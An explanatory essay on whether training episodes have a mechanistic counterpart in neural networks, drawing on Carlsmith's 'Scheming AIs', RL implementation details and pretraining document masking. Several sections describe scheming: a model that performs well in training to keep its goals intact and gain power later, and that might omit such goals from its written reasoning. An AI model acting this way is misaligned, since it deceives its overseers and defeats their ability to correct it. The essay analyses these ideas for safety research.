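# Why training episodes lack a clean mechanistic counterpart inside neural networks

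## What is a training episode, and why look for one inside a network?

A training episode is a stretch of activity that a training process treats as one unit, usually because it scores the stretch as a whole. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives numerical rewards and changes in ways that bring in more reward. A game of chess or a trip through a maze can be an episode. McGill University's *Lecture 5* (2026) also gives the example of a conversation, where the move is the next word or sentence. A factory controller, by contrast, runs without a natural stopping point, and textbooks call its work a continuing task rather than an episodic one.

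Episodes matter to people who work on AI safety because a system might have goals that concern what happens after an episode ends. Such a system could behave well throughout training in order to do something afterwards, and its scores would not reveal this. Some hope to find such goals by examining the neural network itself. But the designers of a training process decide where an episode ends, and it is far from obvious that anything inside the network corresponds to their decision.

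### The coin collector

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of developers training a model to get as many gold coins as possible within ten minutes. We can add that the coins lie in a simulated maze and that the agent makes one move per second, so an episode has 600 moves.

The agent is a neural network, a long calculation that turns an input (a view of the maze) into an output (a probability for each possible move). Weights are the numbers in the network that training changes; between changes they stay the same whatever the agent sees. Activations are the numbers the network computes while processing a particular input, so they change with the view of the maze. The weights determine the agent's policy, the mapping from situations to probabilities of actions.

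Each coin brings a reward of 1. Training aims to raise the return, the sum of the rewards credited to an action. For the first move of an episode the return is

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … + γ⁵⁹⁹R₆₀₀

where R₁ is the reward after the first move, R₂ the reward after the second, and so on. The symbol γ stands for the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which each further step of delay multiplies the weight of a reward. With γ at 1, a coin counts the same whenever it comes. With γ at 0.99, a coin in the last second counts for about a four-hundredth of a coin in the first. With γ at 0 only R₁ matters, and the objective is myopic at the level of the single step. Whatever the value of γ, the sum stops at R₆₀₀. No coin from the 601st second enters it.

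After a batch of episodes, the training algorithm estimates how a tiny change to each weight would alter the expected return. These estimates form the gradient, and a gradient update shifts every weight slightly in the direction that raises the return. Moves that led to more coins than usual become more likely. After enough updates, the agent is good at finding coins.

The agent's record fits both "get as many coins as possible in ten minutes" and "get as many coins as possible over all time". If nothing the agent does in one run affects any other run, both goals lead to the same moves, returns and updates, so more scores of the same kind will never show which goal the agent has learned to pursue.

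Interpretability is the study of what a network's weights and activations represent and how the network computes with them. One of its standard tools is the probe, a small model trained to predict some quantity from the activations. To build a probe for the time remaining, a researcher would record the coin agent's activations over many runs, label each recording with the seconds left on the simulator's clock, and train the probe to predict the label from the activations alone. If the probe predicts well on new runs, the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers use steering, which means changing the activations during a run and checking whether the behaviour changes too.

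### Good behaviour for the sake of later

The agent that wants coins over all time becomes a worry once it has what Carlsmith calls situational awareness, meaning that it understands the process that is training it. It could then work out that neglecting the coins in front of it would lead to updates that change its goal. Its best strategy may be to score well, get through training with its goal intact, and collect coins without constraint afterwards. Carlsmith uses the word "scheming" for performing well in training in order to gain power later.

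The argument that this might happen is about how many goals would lead to good performance in training. If performing well is a useful step towards power, a very wide variety of long-range goals would give a model reason to do it, whereas the non-scheming goals that also produce good performance are much more specific. Training might therefore produce a scheming goal. Carlsmith put the probability at about 25 percent for a goal-directed, situationally aware model somewhat above human level, trained with standard methods on long and varied real-world tasks.

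He also gives reasons to worry less about scheming. Updates might keep changing the model's goals however well it performs, in which case the strategy fails. A schemer also has to reason about its distant goal and about when to defect, which may reduce its reward. And before the model becomes situationally aware, training penalizes a long-range goal whenever it leads the model to give up immediate reward.

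The whole story requires an agent with a long horizon. An agent indifferent to everything after the tenth minute has no later payoff to wait for, though it might still cheat or deceive to get coins within the ten minutes, particularly if the episode were a long one. So it would help to know whether a model has a beyond-episode goal, which is a goal about outcomes after the episode ends. That definition still needs a precise meaning of "episode".

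There is reason to expect such goals to arise without anyone intending them. Carlsmith points out that goals do not come with time limits by default. A model given five minutes for a mathematics problem may learn the goal "solve this problem", with no condition that it stop caring when the five minutes are up. Training it not to care about later outcomes would take extra work. However, a model that spends its five minutes writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem within the next century will score badly, and updates will push against whatever produced the letter.

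Carlsmith describes a second route, in which gradient updates extend a goal's time horizon because the longer-term goal would make the model play along with training and so score better. This route is harder to believe in, because gradient updates make tiny changes to the weights and each change has to improve the return. A curiosity drive with a slightly longer horizon does not obviously produce any scheming. Carlsmith compares the process to turning someone who mostly wants to spend time with family into someone devoted to the far future by slightly adjusting their synapses. He does not rule it out, since people have poor intuitions about what small steps can reach in a space with so many dimensions.

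Before the coin agent has situational awareness, developers can test for long-range goals without looking inside the network. They offer it fewer coins now in exchange for more coins after the episode, and train it not to accept. Once the agent understands training, though, it may refuse the trade as part of its strategy, so a refusal is no longer evidence that it lacks a long-range goal. Developers can also check the agent's written reasoning. *SchemeArena* (2026), a set of stress tests for language-model agents, includes a category for reasoning in which an agent acknowledges that its immediate task conflicts with its long-term goal. But a model hiding such a goal could leave it out of what it writes, so there is still reason to look at activations.

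### Two meanings of "episode"

Carlsmith noticed that "episode" can mean two different things and gave each its own name. The discussion so far has skipped this distinction and assumed that an episode's end is clear.

The intuitive episode is a natural-seeming unit of time that the designers have decided to call an episode, and at the end of which they give reward. For a chess program it might be one game, and for a chatbot one conversation with a user. Carlsmith remarks that the intuitive episode "doesn't have a mechanistic definition". The designers choose it, and nothing about how the training process works makes a stretch of time an episode in this sense. He found the usual definitions in reinforcement learning little help, because they describe an episode as the states between an initial state and a terminal state without saying how those two are designated.

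The incentivized episode is meant to be a fact about training. It is the span of time after a model acts that training actively punishes the model for failing to optimize over. Carlsmith describes this causally: the agent makes a move, the move leads to coins, and a later update depends on how many coins there were. Consequences that come too late to affect any update fall outside the episode. If training runs from January 1 to July 1, the incentivized episode can be at most six months long, because no update depended on anything later. It can also be far shorter, and for the coin collector it is at most ten minutes.

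The unit that designers call an episode often coincides with the incentivized episode, and designers tend to choose it so that it will. Reward comes at the end of the unit, the environment resets, and actions in one run have no evident way to influence another. These features don't guarantee a match, though. Carlsmith imagines an agent that each day can either take a reward of 1 for itself or pass a reward of 10 to the next day's agent. The designers call each day an episode, but if the training method pushes the agent towards passing the reward on, the day is not the incentivized episode.

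Selection on top of ordinary training can have the same effect. In another of his examples, developers have a thousand agents play a hundred games of StarCraft each, with updates along the way, and then keep the agent that does best in the final game. An agent able to sacrifice early games for a stronger finish would have an advantage, so the incentive spans all hundred games, even though the developers call each game an episode.

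*Scheming AIs* uses "episode" throughout to mean the incentivized episode, so a beyond-episode goal is a goal about outcomes after that episode ends. Carlsmith worried about this choice because most people use the word to mean something closer to the intuitive episode, and a reader who confuses the two will be wrongly reassured to hear that training only rewards performance "on the episode".

### Collman's objection

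Carlsmith first describes the incentivized episode as the unit of time for which "we can know by definition" that training does not directly pressure the model to care about anything later. In a comment under Carlsmith's section on episodes, Joe Collman objected that we can't know this by definition. He argued that we know by definition only which events do the incentivizing, and that which goals they incentivize is an empirical question. He therefore considered "incentivizing episode" a better term.

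In Collman's main example, developers reward a model, before some chosen moment, for behaving as if it cares about what happens after that moment. With superb interpretability tools, they could instead reward the internal patterns that constitute caring about the later period. Every reward arrives inside the episode, yet the training aims directly at a beyond-episode goal, so a definition that implies no direct pressure towards such a goal must be flawed. Collman concedes that the example is contrived, but thinks subtler versions could occur unnoticed. The same reasoning applies in arithmetic, where keeping x small also keeps x² small, even if only x is controlled directly. If good performance within the episode makes some longer-range goal more likely, then training for the performance is training for the goal.

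Carlsmith had already partly made this point. He considers a company that wants a model to pursue long-term profit, and so rewards short-term actions that look likely to produce it. With good enough oversight, the policy that earns the most reward might be one that really does aim at long-term profit. He agrees that it is natural to describe such training as directly pressuring the model towards the longer goal. He still calls the goal "beyond-episode", because the updates depend on a supervisor's prediction of the profits rather than on the profits themselves, and he admits that a precise definition might be tricky. Later, he says the most salient reason to doubt that beyond-episode goals will arise naturally is that training, "by definition", doesn't directly pressure the model towards them. Having granted so much, he can't rely on the definition to support that argument, and Collman is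 right about that step. Whether training favours longer goals depends on the reward, the task and the kinds of solution that gradient updates tend to find.

The premise still holds, however. Whether coins from the 601st second count toward any return is a fact about the training process, whatever the agent's goals turn out to be. The answer can also differ from what the designers' episode labels imply, which is why the two concepts were separated.

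Collman goes further and suggests that the only period we can safely mark off is the whole of training. In a loose sense, causal influence does extend that far, because a move in the first run affects an update, and the updated weights affect the moves, and therefore the updates, in the second run. But on Carlsmith's account, at least some common algorithms give the first move no credit for the second run's coins. They make the rewarded actions within an episode more likely, but do not reinforce whatever led to a favourable start. If "causally sensitive" means that training credits a consequence back to the action that produced it, the coin agent's incentivized episode is still ten minutes at most. However, Carlsmith calls his own understanding here hazy, and Krueger and colleagues found settings in which a supposedly myopic algorithm learned to cooperate across the episode boundary.

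### An edge outside the network

A beyond-episode goal, then, is a goal about the world that someone classifies by comparing it with a window in the training process. The network need not contain that comparison. Carlsmith says explicitly that even a within-episode goal need not refer to an episode. For example, a model might care whether its answer to a user is honest but not care what the answer leads to. Its concern would end before the episode does, without the model representing where the episode ends.

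A further difficulty is that Carlsmith defines the episode in calendar time, but a network may track other units, such as steps in a simulation or words exchanged with a user. The coin agent could learn to work within 600 moves without representing ten minutes at all. If the simulator runs at double speed or is paused overnight, 600 moves no longer take ten minutes. Carlsmith thinks this makes beyond-episode goals more likely, since a goal confined to the episode has to be confined to some stretch of calendar time. He also worries that talking about episodes so much will make them seem a more natural unit for a model's motivations than they are. Alex Ray, who worked on the Safety Gym project, goes further and tentatively predicts that episode boundaries are "weak and permeable" and will probably become obsolete.

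It is also unclear why training would build a representation of the boundary into the network. Tracking the time remaining could earn the coin agent a few extra coins if it led the agent to prefer nearby coins in the final seconds. But when actions in one run can't affect another, the agent gets no feedback on how it treats the transition between runs, so training reinforces a special response to that transition no more than a response to some arbitrary pattern on the maze walls.

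The researcher might also want to use a probe to detect beyond-episode goals. The probe would need examples labelled by whether the goal stops at the 600th move or continues past it. The simulator's clock could supply labels for the time remaining, but labels for these goals seem to require the episode's boundary, which the designers set in the training process, outside the network. If the network has no boundary of its own, it is unclear what the probe should look for.

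## Where in the training process does the episode boundary appear?

Designers set the episode boundary in a few lines of the software that runs training. At the end of an episode, this software usually stops adding rewards to the return, sets the next state's predicted value to zero, resets the environment to a starting state, and clears any memory the agent has built up. Programmers often make these four steps happen at once, so the end of an episode looks like a single event. But each step has its own code, and the steps can happen at different times.

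### One update, step by step

Suppose the designers train the coin agent with a policy gradient method, which directly adjusts the probabilities of moves. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) goes through the code of PPO, a popular method of this kind.

Training starts with the agent acting in an environment, which much research code handles through the interface that *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes. The "reset" function puts the environment in an initial state and begins an episode. The "step" function carries out the agent's move and returns a new observation and a reward, along with a signal if the episode has ended. In the basic PPO program, the network receives only the observation, and the end-of-episode signal goes to the training software.

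Next the program records the observation, the move, the reward and a termination flag, which is 1 when the episode has ended and 0 otherwise. When the coin agent makes its 600th move, the program sets the flag to 1 and immediately resets the maze. The network's next input is the opening view of a new run, which it processes like any other input.

The program stops collecting data and computes the returns after a fixed number of moves, which need not match the end of an episode. If the program runs two mazes in parallel and collects 100 moves from each before updating, the coin agent's weights change six times during every ten-minute episode. PPO can therefore learn from games with episodes that last 100,000 steps, and even from environments that never end.

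Finally the program updates the weights. In the simplest policy gradient method, the update is proportional to

Σₜ Gₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ)

where π(aₜ|sₜ) is the probability that the policy gives to move aₜ in situation sₜ. The term ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) is the direction in which to shift the weights to make that move more likely, and Gₜ, the return from that move onward, sets how far to shift them. For an agent without memory, the only place for the boundary in this formula is Gₜ, because the other factor depends on nothing but the network, its input and the move.

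Suppose six moves bring rewards of 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and 10, with no discounting. If the episode ends after the third move, the first move has a return of 1. If the episode continues through all six, the first move has a return of 11, and the update reinforces it eleven times as strongly. The network computed the same thing in both cases. The designers could even decide where the episode ends after the run is over, since the program needs only the stored rewards to calculate the returns.

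### The termination flag in the value target

Returns from whole episodes are noisy and slow to arrive, so many algorithms also learn a value estimate V(s), a prediction of the return from situation s onward. Suppose a move brings reward r and leads to situation s′. Training then pulls the estimate for the earlier situation towards the target

y = r + γ(1 − d)V(s′)

where d is the termination flag. Using one prediction to train another in this way is known as bootstrapping. When d is 1, the second term vanishes and the target is just r. *ReBound* (2026), a paper on training agents to drive, gives a version of this formula in which a collision sets the flag. The algorithm then estimates the return only up to the first collision.

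With r = 1, γ = 0.9 and V(s′) = 10, the algorithm's learning target for the move is 1 if a single bit in the training software marks the episode as ended, and 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 if it does not.

The target designers want depends on why the episode ended. Towers and colleagues distinguish termination, where the environment has reached a final state such as success or failure, from truncation, where time ran out. Their example is a car that must complete a set number of laps. If the finish line is a termination, the car can cross it on course for a crash, because the episode ends before the crash happens. If it is a truncation, the algorithm adds the estimated value of the car's last state to the target, so the agent learns to drive as though the race will continue and gives up some speed on the final lap.

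Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) write in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that it is a common mistake to treat a time limit as a true ending when the task has no limit. They trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, in episodes of only 200 steps, but kept bootstrapping when the time ran out. The robot learned to hop for at least a million steps. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports significant improvements from the same correction, particularly for two simulated walkers that often reach their time limit. The official PPO code contains the error. In a pole-balancing task with a limit of 500 steps, it treats a pole that is still standing at step 500 like one that has fallen. The ICLR Blog Track post points this out but keeps the error to reproduce the original results.

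The Hopper result complicates the idea of an incentivized episode. No run lasted beyond 200 steps, so no update depended on actual events after that point. But the updates did depend on V(s′), a prediction of what would have happened next, so they favoured reaching step 200 in a state from which Hopper could continue. Because Carlsmith's definition excludes predictions, the incentivized episode is still at most 200 steps, although training produced behaviour that works for 5,000 times as long. This is not evidence that Hopper has a long-range goal, since a steady gait is enough to keep it upright. However, it shows that frequent resets do not guarantee that training ignores longer-term outcomes.

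### Cuts that fall at different times

In the Hopper experiment, the environment resets but the value target continues. The reverse can happen in Atari games where the player has several lives. A common PPO setting marks the loss of one life as the end of an episode, although the game continues with the remaining lives. Machado and colleagues recommended against this setting in 2018, but it is part of the official code.

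*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further in separating the objective from the simulator. When the agent violates a safety constraint, the algorithm multiplies the discount by a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the violation gets worse. A severe violation removes almost all the weight from later rewards, which effectively ends the episode for learning even though the simulator keeps running.

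The agent's memory may also carry over between episodes, because resetting the environment does not reset the memory. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, says that at the start of a new episode the agent "will typically also reinitialize its own internal state". In the version of PPO that uses an LSTM, a network that carries a set of numbers forward from each step to the next, the program uses the end-of-episode flag to reset those numbers to zero. SB3 Contrib, a software library, leaves part of this to the user, who has to pass in a signal for the start of each episode when running a trained agent, or the memory carries over.

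The surrounding program clears the memory, and this is the only one of the four cuts that directly changes the network's activations. A network might learn to treat a blank memory as a sign that a new episode has started. Some designers also feed the flag to the network as an input, which gives it much more information about the boundary.

Language models are a partial exception, because their own output can end the episode. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement. Each token (a word or piece of a word) is an action, and an episode is one complete response, which ends when the model produces an end-of-sequence token or reaches a maximum length. The discount factor is normally 1 and there is often a single reward at the end, so every token in the response has the same return. Something in the network must therefore make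 the end-of-sequence token likely at the right moment, but it tracks the end of a response. Designers could credit that response with rewards from the rest of a conversation by changing how they compute returns, without changing the token.

### Why the next episode's rewards average to zero

Now suppose the coin agent's designers forget to cut the return between runs, so that moves in the first run also get credit for coins in the second. If nothing the agent does in the first run can influence the second, then on average this mistake has no effect and doesn't train the agent to care about later runs.

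Let a be a move that the agent makes in situation s during the first run, and let R′ be a reward from a later run. Leaving out the cut adds the term R′∇log π(a|s) to the update. If R′ is independent of both the situation and the move, the average of this product is the product of the averages:

E[R′∇log π(a|s)] = E[R′] × E[∇log π(a|s)]

The second average is zero. In any given situation the agent picks each move with probability π(a|s), and ∇log π(a|s) equals ∇π(a|s)/π(a|s), so the probabilities cancel:

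Σₐ π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) = Σₐ ∇π(a|s) = ∇Σₐ π(a|s) = ∇1 = 0

The last step holds because the probabilities of all the moves add up to 1 whatever the weights are. Making one move more likely therefore makes others less likely, and over many samples these changes average out.

For example, suppose the agent turns left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2. Suppose also that increasing one weight by a small amount raises the first probability by that amount and lowers the second by the same amount. For that weight, ∇log π is 1/0.8 = 1.25 after a left turn and −1/0.2 = −5 after a right turn. If the second run brings 10 coins either way, the extra term is 12.5 after a left turn and −50 after a right turn. The average is 0.8 × 12.5 − 0.2 × 50 = 0.

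So the expected update is the same with or without the cut. Individual updates differ because the extra term jumps between 12.5 and −50, and this noise slows learning. Practitioners already drop rewards that came before an action for the same reason. OpenAI's *Extra Material*, part of an online course, sets out to prove that an action should get no reinforcement from those rewards. *Policy Gradients*, a set of Stanford course notes, adds that dropping them reduces the noise without biasing the estimate. When the reset is complete, cutting the return at the boundary also reduces noise without adding bias, because it removes only later rewards that the action can't influence.

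This makes the earlier point about the coin agent's two possible goals more precise. Training for coins within ten minutes gives the same expected update as training for coins over all runs, so that update does not distinguish the two goals. If training does favour the longer-term goal, it does so for some reason other than the later coins.

The argument needs several assumptions:

- The reset has to be complete. If the agent can hide coins where the next run will find them, or if the designers choose harder mazes after a good score, then R′ depends on earlier moves and cutting it changes what the agent learns. Incomplete resets are common when a system trains while in use.
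- The agent must carry no memory from one run to the next. Otherwise it could spend the first run exploring and use what it found in the second. An uncut return would reinforce the exploration, whereas a cut return would penalize the lost coins.
- The agent's moves must not change when the later rewards arrive. The coin agent's runs always last 600 moves. If a run ended when the agent found an exit, and γ were 0.9, leaving ten moves sooner would make the next run's rewards count nearly three times as much in an uncut return. The agent would have a reason to hurry even if every maze were freshly made.
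- The weights have to stay the same across the runs in question. An update after the first run depends on the moves in that run, and it changes how well the agent plays the second. With an uncut return spanning both, training could reinforce moves because they lead to useful updates.
- The algorithm has to use actual returns in the plain formula above. PPO rescales the credit for each small batch of moves by its standard deviation and shrinks gradients that are too large, so extra noise can alter the update even when its average is zero. Errors in a learned value estimate can also favour some moves over others.

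The racing car and Hopper fall outside the result for a different reason. In those cases the algorithm adds the predicted value of the agent's last state before any reset, and this value depends on the agent's moves. The zero average applies only to rewards from the new run after the reset.

The same cancellation answers a question Carlsmith raises in a footnote about the agent that can give 10 to the next day's agent. He wonders whether an agent that inherits 10 from a generous predecessor will get more reward than expected, so that training reinforces the generous policy. The plain policy gradient does not reinforce generosity this way because, given the current weights and what the agent observes, its choice today has no effect on whether it inherited the 10. The inherited 10 therefore adds noise that averages to zero. Q-learning, the algorithm that sometimes learned to cooperate in Krueger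 and colleagues' experiments, instead values each action by the average reward that has come with it so far. If generous days tend to follow one another, generosity gets a high average, even though each day's reward stops at the end of the day.

### Writing episodes as one continuing task

The boundary can also disappear from the mathematics. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, puts episodic and continuing tasks into one notation by adding an absorbing state, which leads only to itself and always gives a reward of zero. An episode with rewards of 1, 1 and 1 becomes an endless sequence of 1, 1, 1 followed by zeros. The sum is 3 either way, so the formula for the return no longer needs a final step.

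The chapter also describes balancing a pole on a moving cart as both an episodic and a continuing task. The episodic version can give a reward of 1 for every step until the pole falls. The continuing version can give −1 for each fall, including those after the first, and discount future rewards. In both versions, the agent does best by keeping the pole up for as long as possible.

An absorbing state is an accounting device, though, and the agent can never leave it. To begin another episode, the software has to move the agent to a starting state, a step that isn't in the mathematics. Towers and colleagues note a similar gap between theory and code: their software's check for a terminal state has no counterpart in the classical description of an environment, and they include it for practical reasons.

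White (2016), in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, removes the need for the extra state. She lets the discount depend on the transition, meaning the state the agent leaves, the action it takes and the state it reaches. The return becomes

G = R₁ + γ₁R₂ + γ₁γ₂R₃ + …

where γ₁ is the discount on the first transition, γ₂ the discount on the second, and so on. A single discount of zero wipes out everything after it. Her example is a chain of three states in which every move costs 1 and the agent finishes by moving right from the third state, which takes it back to the first. She sets the discount to 0 on that one transition and to 1 on all the others. The returns are the same as in the episodic version, but the agent now just keeps moving around a world that never stops.

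White also shows why the zero discount has to go on a transition rather than a state. If the discount were 0 whenever the agent arrived in the first state, finishing the chain would have the right value, but stepping back from the second state to the first would also count as finishing, with a penalty of only 1. Putting the zero on the third state would end the count one move too early. No state in the chain marks the end of an episode. If the coin agent's network ran in this world without memory and received only the current state as input, its activations in the first state would be identical whether it had just finished an episode or just stepped back.

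A discount between 0 and 1 gives a partial boundary. White tests this with a simulated taxi that has to collect a passenger and drive to a destination, with an extra penalty for turning that doubles when the passenger is on board. With a discount of 0 at the pickup, the taxi learns to reach the passenger with as little turning as possible, regardless of which way it will face afterwards, and the trip scores −8. With a discount of 0.1 at the pickup and 0.99 elsewhere, later penalties count enough that the taxi learns to approach from a better direction, and the trip scores −7.7, the best possible result.

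## Does language-model pretraining have episodes?

The designers of White's chain and taxi tasks can use the discount to mark a boundary even though the tasks never reset, but language-model pretraining has no discount. In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text, without taking actions or earning rewards. A token, a document, a training sequence or the whole run could each be called an episode, though none fits well. The document comes closest, but only when engineers prevent the network from using one document's text to predict tokens in another, which most did not do for years.

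### What next-token training scores

At each position in a text, the network outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The loss at position i is

ℓᵢ = −log P(xᵢ₊₁ | x₁, …, xᵢ)

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the tokens of the text. If the network gave the actual next token a probability of 0.25, the loss is 1.39. At a probability of 0.5 it is 0.69. Training adds up the losses over all positions and shifts the weights to lower the total.

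During pretraining, the network receives the actual text regardless of what it predicted. If it predicts "dog" and the text has "cat", the next position receives "cat". A prediction therefore can't change the text that follows or make later tokens easier to predict. Carlsmith's incentivized episode is a span of consequences, and the only consequence of a prediction in pretraining is its own loss. That suggests an episode of one token, like a discount factor of 0 in reinforcement learning.

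### Why a single token is not the unit

However, the network also produces activations at each position, and later positions use them. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets a position use activations from earlier positions. The activations at position 3 therefore affect the predictions at positions 3, 4, 5 and beyond. When training computes how to lower the loss at position 5, the gradient flows back through attention into the computation at position 3.

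Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write this as a double sum. Suppose each position i had its own copy of the weights, θᵢ. In a real network all the copies are equal, and the gradient for a text of n tokens is

∇ℓ = Σᵢ₌₁ⁿ Σⱼ₌ᵢⁿ ∇θᵢ ℓⱼ

where ∇θᵢ ℓⱼ is the effect on the loss at position j of changing the weights used at position i. The terms with j equal to i train each position for its own prediction. The terms with j greater than i train earlier computation to serve later predictions. With eight tokens there are 36 terms, and 28 of them are of the second kind.

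Training could therefore build a network that computes something at position 3 that is useless for predicting the next token but helps at position 20. Wu and colleagues call this pre-caching. In their alternative explanation, which they call breadcrumbs, the network computes only features that help with the present prediction, and those features happen to be useful at later positions too. To distinguish the two, they trained some networks myopically, by deleting every term with j greater than i. Later positions could still use earlier activations, but no later loss shaped those activations. The difference in loss between ordinary and myopic training measures how much pre-caching matters.

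The first experiment used a task that rewards pre-caching. Each position receives a random number x and a flag that is 1 with probability p. When the flag is 0, the correct output is x. When it is 1, the correct output is the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. Computing ten sines at once is too much for one layer, so a two-layer network does best to compute each sine as its number arrives, although that sine never helps at its own position. With p at 0.3, ordinary training reached a normalized loss of 0.0030 and myopic training 1.03, little better than the 1.26 from always outputting zero. With p at 0.01, each sine has about a 90 percent chance of never being needed, but ordinary training still reached a much lower loss than myopic training, 0.096 versus 1.10.

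The gap was much smaller on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, on passages of 64 tokens. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not read earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, so myopic training kept about 94 percent of the benefit of context. The myopic network did slightly better at the start of a text, where there is little earlier context to use, and worse later on. Wu and colleagues concluded that breadcrumbs explain most of what happens in models of this size.

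Among the Pythia models tested, which ranged from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap grew with size. These runs started from models that had already undergone ordinary pretraining, so part of the growth may reflect how much the larger models already relied on pre-caching. The largest model tested is also much smaller than the open models of 2026, which have hundreds of billions of parameters.

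### What later work adds

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found a second way, besides pre-caching, for a network to acquire features that don't help predict the next token. Every position uses the same weights, so a feature learned because it helps at one position also appears at others where it has no use. Removing the cross-position terms does not prevent this.

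Both routes showed up in a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Some squares don't affect which moves are legal next, and training for the immediate prediction had no measurable effect on how the network represented them. The network still represented these squares, though less accurately than the others, because of pre-caching and shared weights. Each training text was a complete game, which the designers of an Othello-playing agent would call an episode, but the games were random and the loss never depended on who won.

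Rofin and colleagues also trained very small models on children's stories and found a much larger gap than Wu and colleagues had, with a loss of 2.53 for ordinary training and 3.29 for myopic training. Because these models were so small, size alone can't explain the larger gap. The two studies also used different data and methods. Wu and colleagues still let later losses train the weights that convert earlier activations into a form attention can use, whereas Rofin and colleagues blocked this too, which may account for some of the extra loss.

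Probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations did about as well after myopic training, so these models did not need pre-caching for simple grammar. Pre-caching did help build a feature for how far into the original story a token was, even though the input was only a 64-token excerpt. That feature is the closest thing in these experiments to a representation of position within a document, and it measures distance from the beginning rather than from the end.

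Rofin and colleagues compared features in Gemma 2, a larger model from Google, by how much they affected later predictions relative to the next one. The features most useful for predicting tokens up to five places ahead tended to be those that mainly helped predict the next token, as the breadcrumbs explanation predicts. This method examines only the finished model, so it can't show how the features arose. How much a model computes for later tokens also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that next-token training produces forward-looking computation in path-finding problems that require it.

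Pre-caching prepares the network's own later predictions. It is not a goal about the future of the text, which is already fixed. Still, it means the unit of training can't be a single token, because the updates depend on how computation at one token affects the loss at others. How far that influence extends depends on which earlier positions a later one can access.

### Documents in a packed sequence

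Hardware processes fixed-length sequences most efficiently, but documents vary in length. Engineers therefore pack several documents into one sequence, usually with an end-of-sequence token after each, and cut whatever doesn't fit. They also choose an attention mask, which determines which positions each token can attend to. An ordinary causal mask lets each token attend to everything before it in the sequence, including unrelated documents. A document mask restricts it to earlier tokens in its own document.

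*Screening Is Enough* (2026), a paper on an alternative to standard attention, gives an example of packing. Two documents, (a, b, c, d) and (e, f, g, h, i), go into a sequence of length eight. The network receives a, b, c, d, e, f, g, h, and its targets are b, c, d, the end-of-sequence token, f, g, h, i. Under a causal mask, this sequence has all 36 terms of the double sum. A document mask removes the 16 that link a loss in the second document to computation in the first, which leaves 20. No gradient then crosses the boundary between the documents, so each document is a real unit of training. The boundary also affects the activations directly, because the mask determines which positions feed into each one.

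The network's input may or may not mark this edge. In the example, the end-of-sequence token appears only as a target, so the network learns to predict an ending at d but never reads a marker. *Screening Is Enough* gives a reason for keeping the token out of the input. If it were included, the network would have to predict the first word of an unrelated document from it, or the token would have no target. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection includes the token in the input for its Beam model but leaves out the target, by skipping the loss on the first token of each new document. It also restarts position numbers with each document.

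Training pushes the network to estimate when a document is about to end, so the network plausibly represents that boundary. But the boundary belongs to the text and can differ from the boundary in the gradient. Reflection cut long documents into pieces that each filled a 16,000-token sequence, then scattered the pieces through the training data. The end-of-sequence token appeared only at a document's true end. Where a document was cut, the gradient stopped without any marker, and the cuts fell in new, random places each time training repeated the data, so the network had no way to learn where they were. In a later stage of training, Reflection switched to a packing method that keeps documents whole.

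### A boundary that engineers can switch off

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes packing documents together during pretraining without a mask to block attention between them. For the company's next main model, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports using such a mask. What counted as a document did not change, but the gradient stopped at the end of a document only in V4's pretraining.

*Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training* (Zhao, Qu and colleagues, 2024) compared 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on the same documents with each kind of mask. The document mask improved prediction, lowering average perplexity from 9.172 to 8.410 with sequences of about 2,000 tokens and from 9.065 to 8.079 with sequences of about 8,000. It also made training about 4 percent less efficient. Computer code gained the most, with perplexity falling from 7.496 to 5.010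 in the longer sequences. *KORMo* (2025), a report on an open Korean-English model, found a smaller advantage in a trial with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, where the average benchmark score was 44.48 percent with the document mask and 43.38 percent without it. The final KORMo model was trained with the document mask.

These gains seem to come from removing distractions rather than from keeping documents separate. When Zhao and colleagues kept the causal mask but packed similar documents together, they got about four fifths of the improvement in perplexity. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) likewise found that the document mask helped with ordinary data but removing it helped when neighbouring documents were related, at least if training went over the natural data more than once. The *Trillion 7B Technical Report* (2025) describes deliberately letting attention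 run between documents in different languages, so that a model could connect English and Korean text in the same sequence.

Attention across documents can also change how fast a model learns. *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) found that a model needed more documents to converge when they were packed together during training. Blocking attention between documents removed the difference.

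Without a document mask, the gradient can cross the whole packed sequence, so perhaps the sequence is the episode. Its length, however, is an engineering choice and changes during training. DeepSeek-V4's training sequences grew from about 4,000 tokens to a million. If each sequence is an episode, its episodes became about 250 times longer, even though the network was predicting the next token throughout.

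### Why the whole run is not one episode

As in the coin agent's training, each update affects everything after it but receives no credit for those effects, because the gradient for a batch of text measures only how the current weights affect the losses in that batch.

The model's predictions also have little chance to influence later data. Reflection fixed the text and order of Beam's pretraining sequences before the run began, though it could replace the unused part if better data arrived. In the next stage, its engineers checked how often the model solved certain problems and picked ones near the limit of its ability. The model's earlier behaviour then influenced later data, but no gradient rewarded it for that influence.

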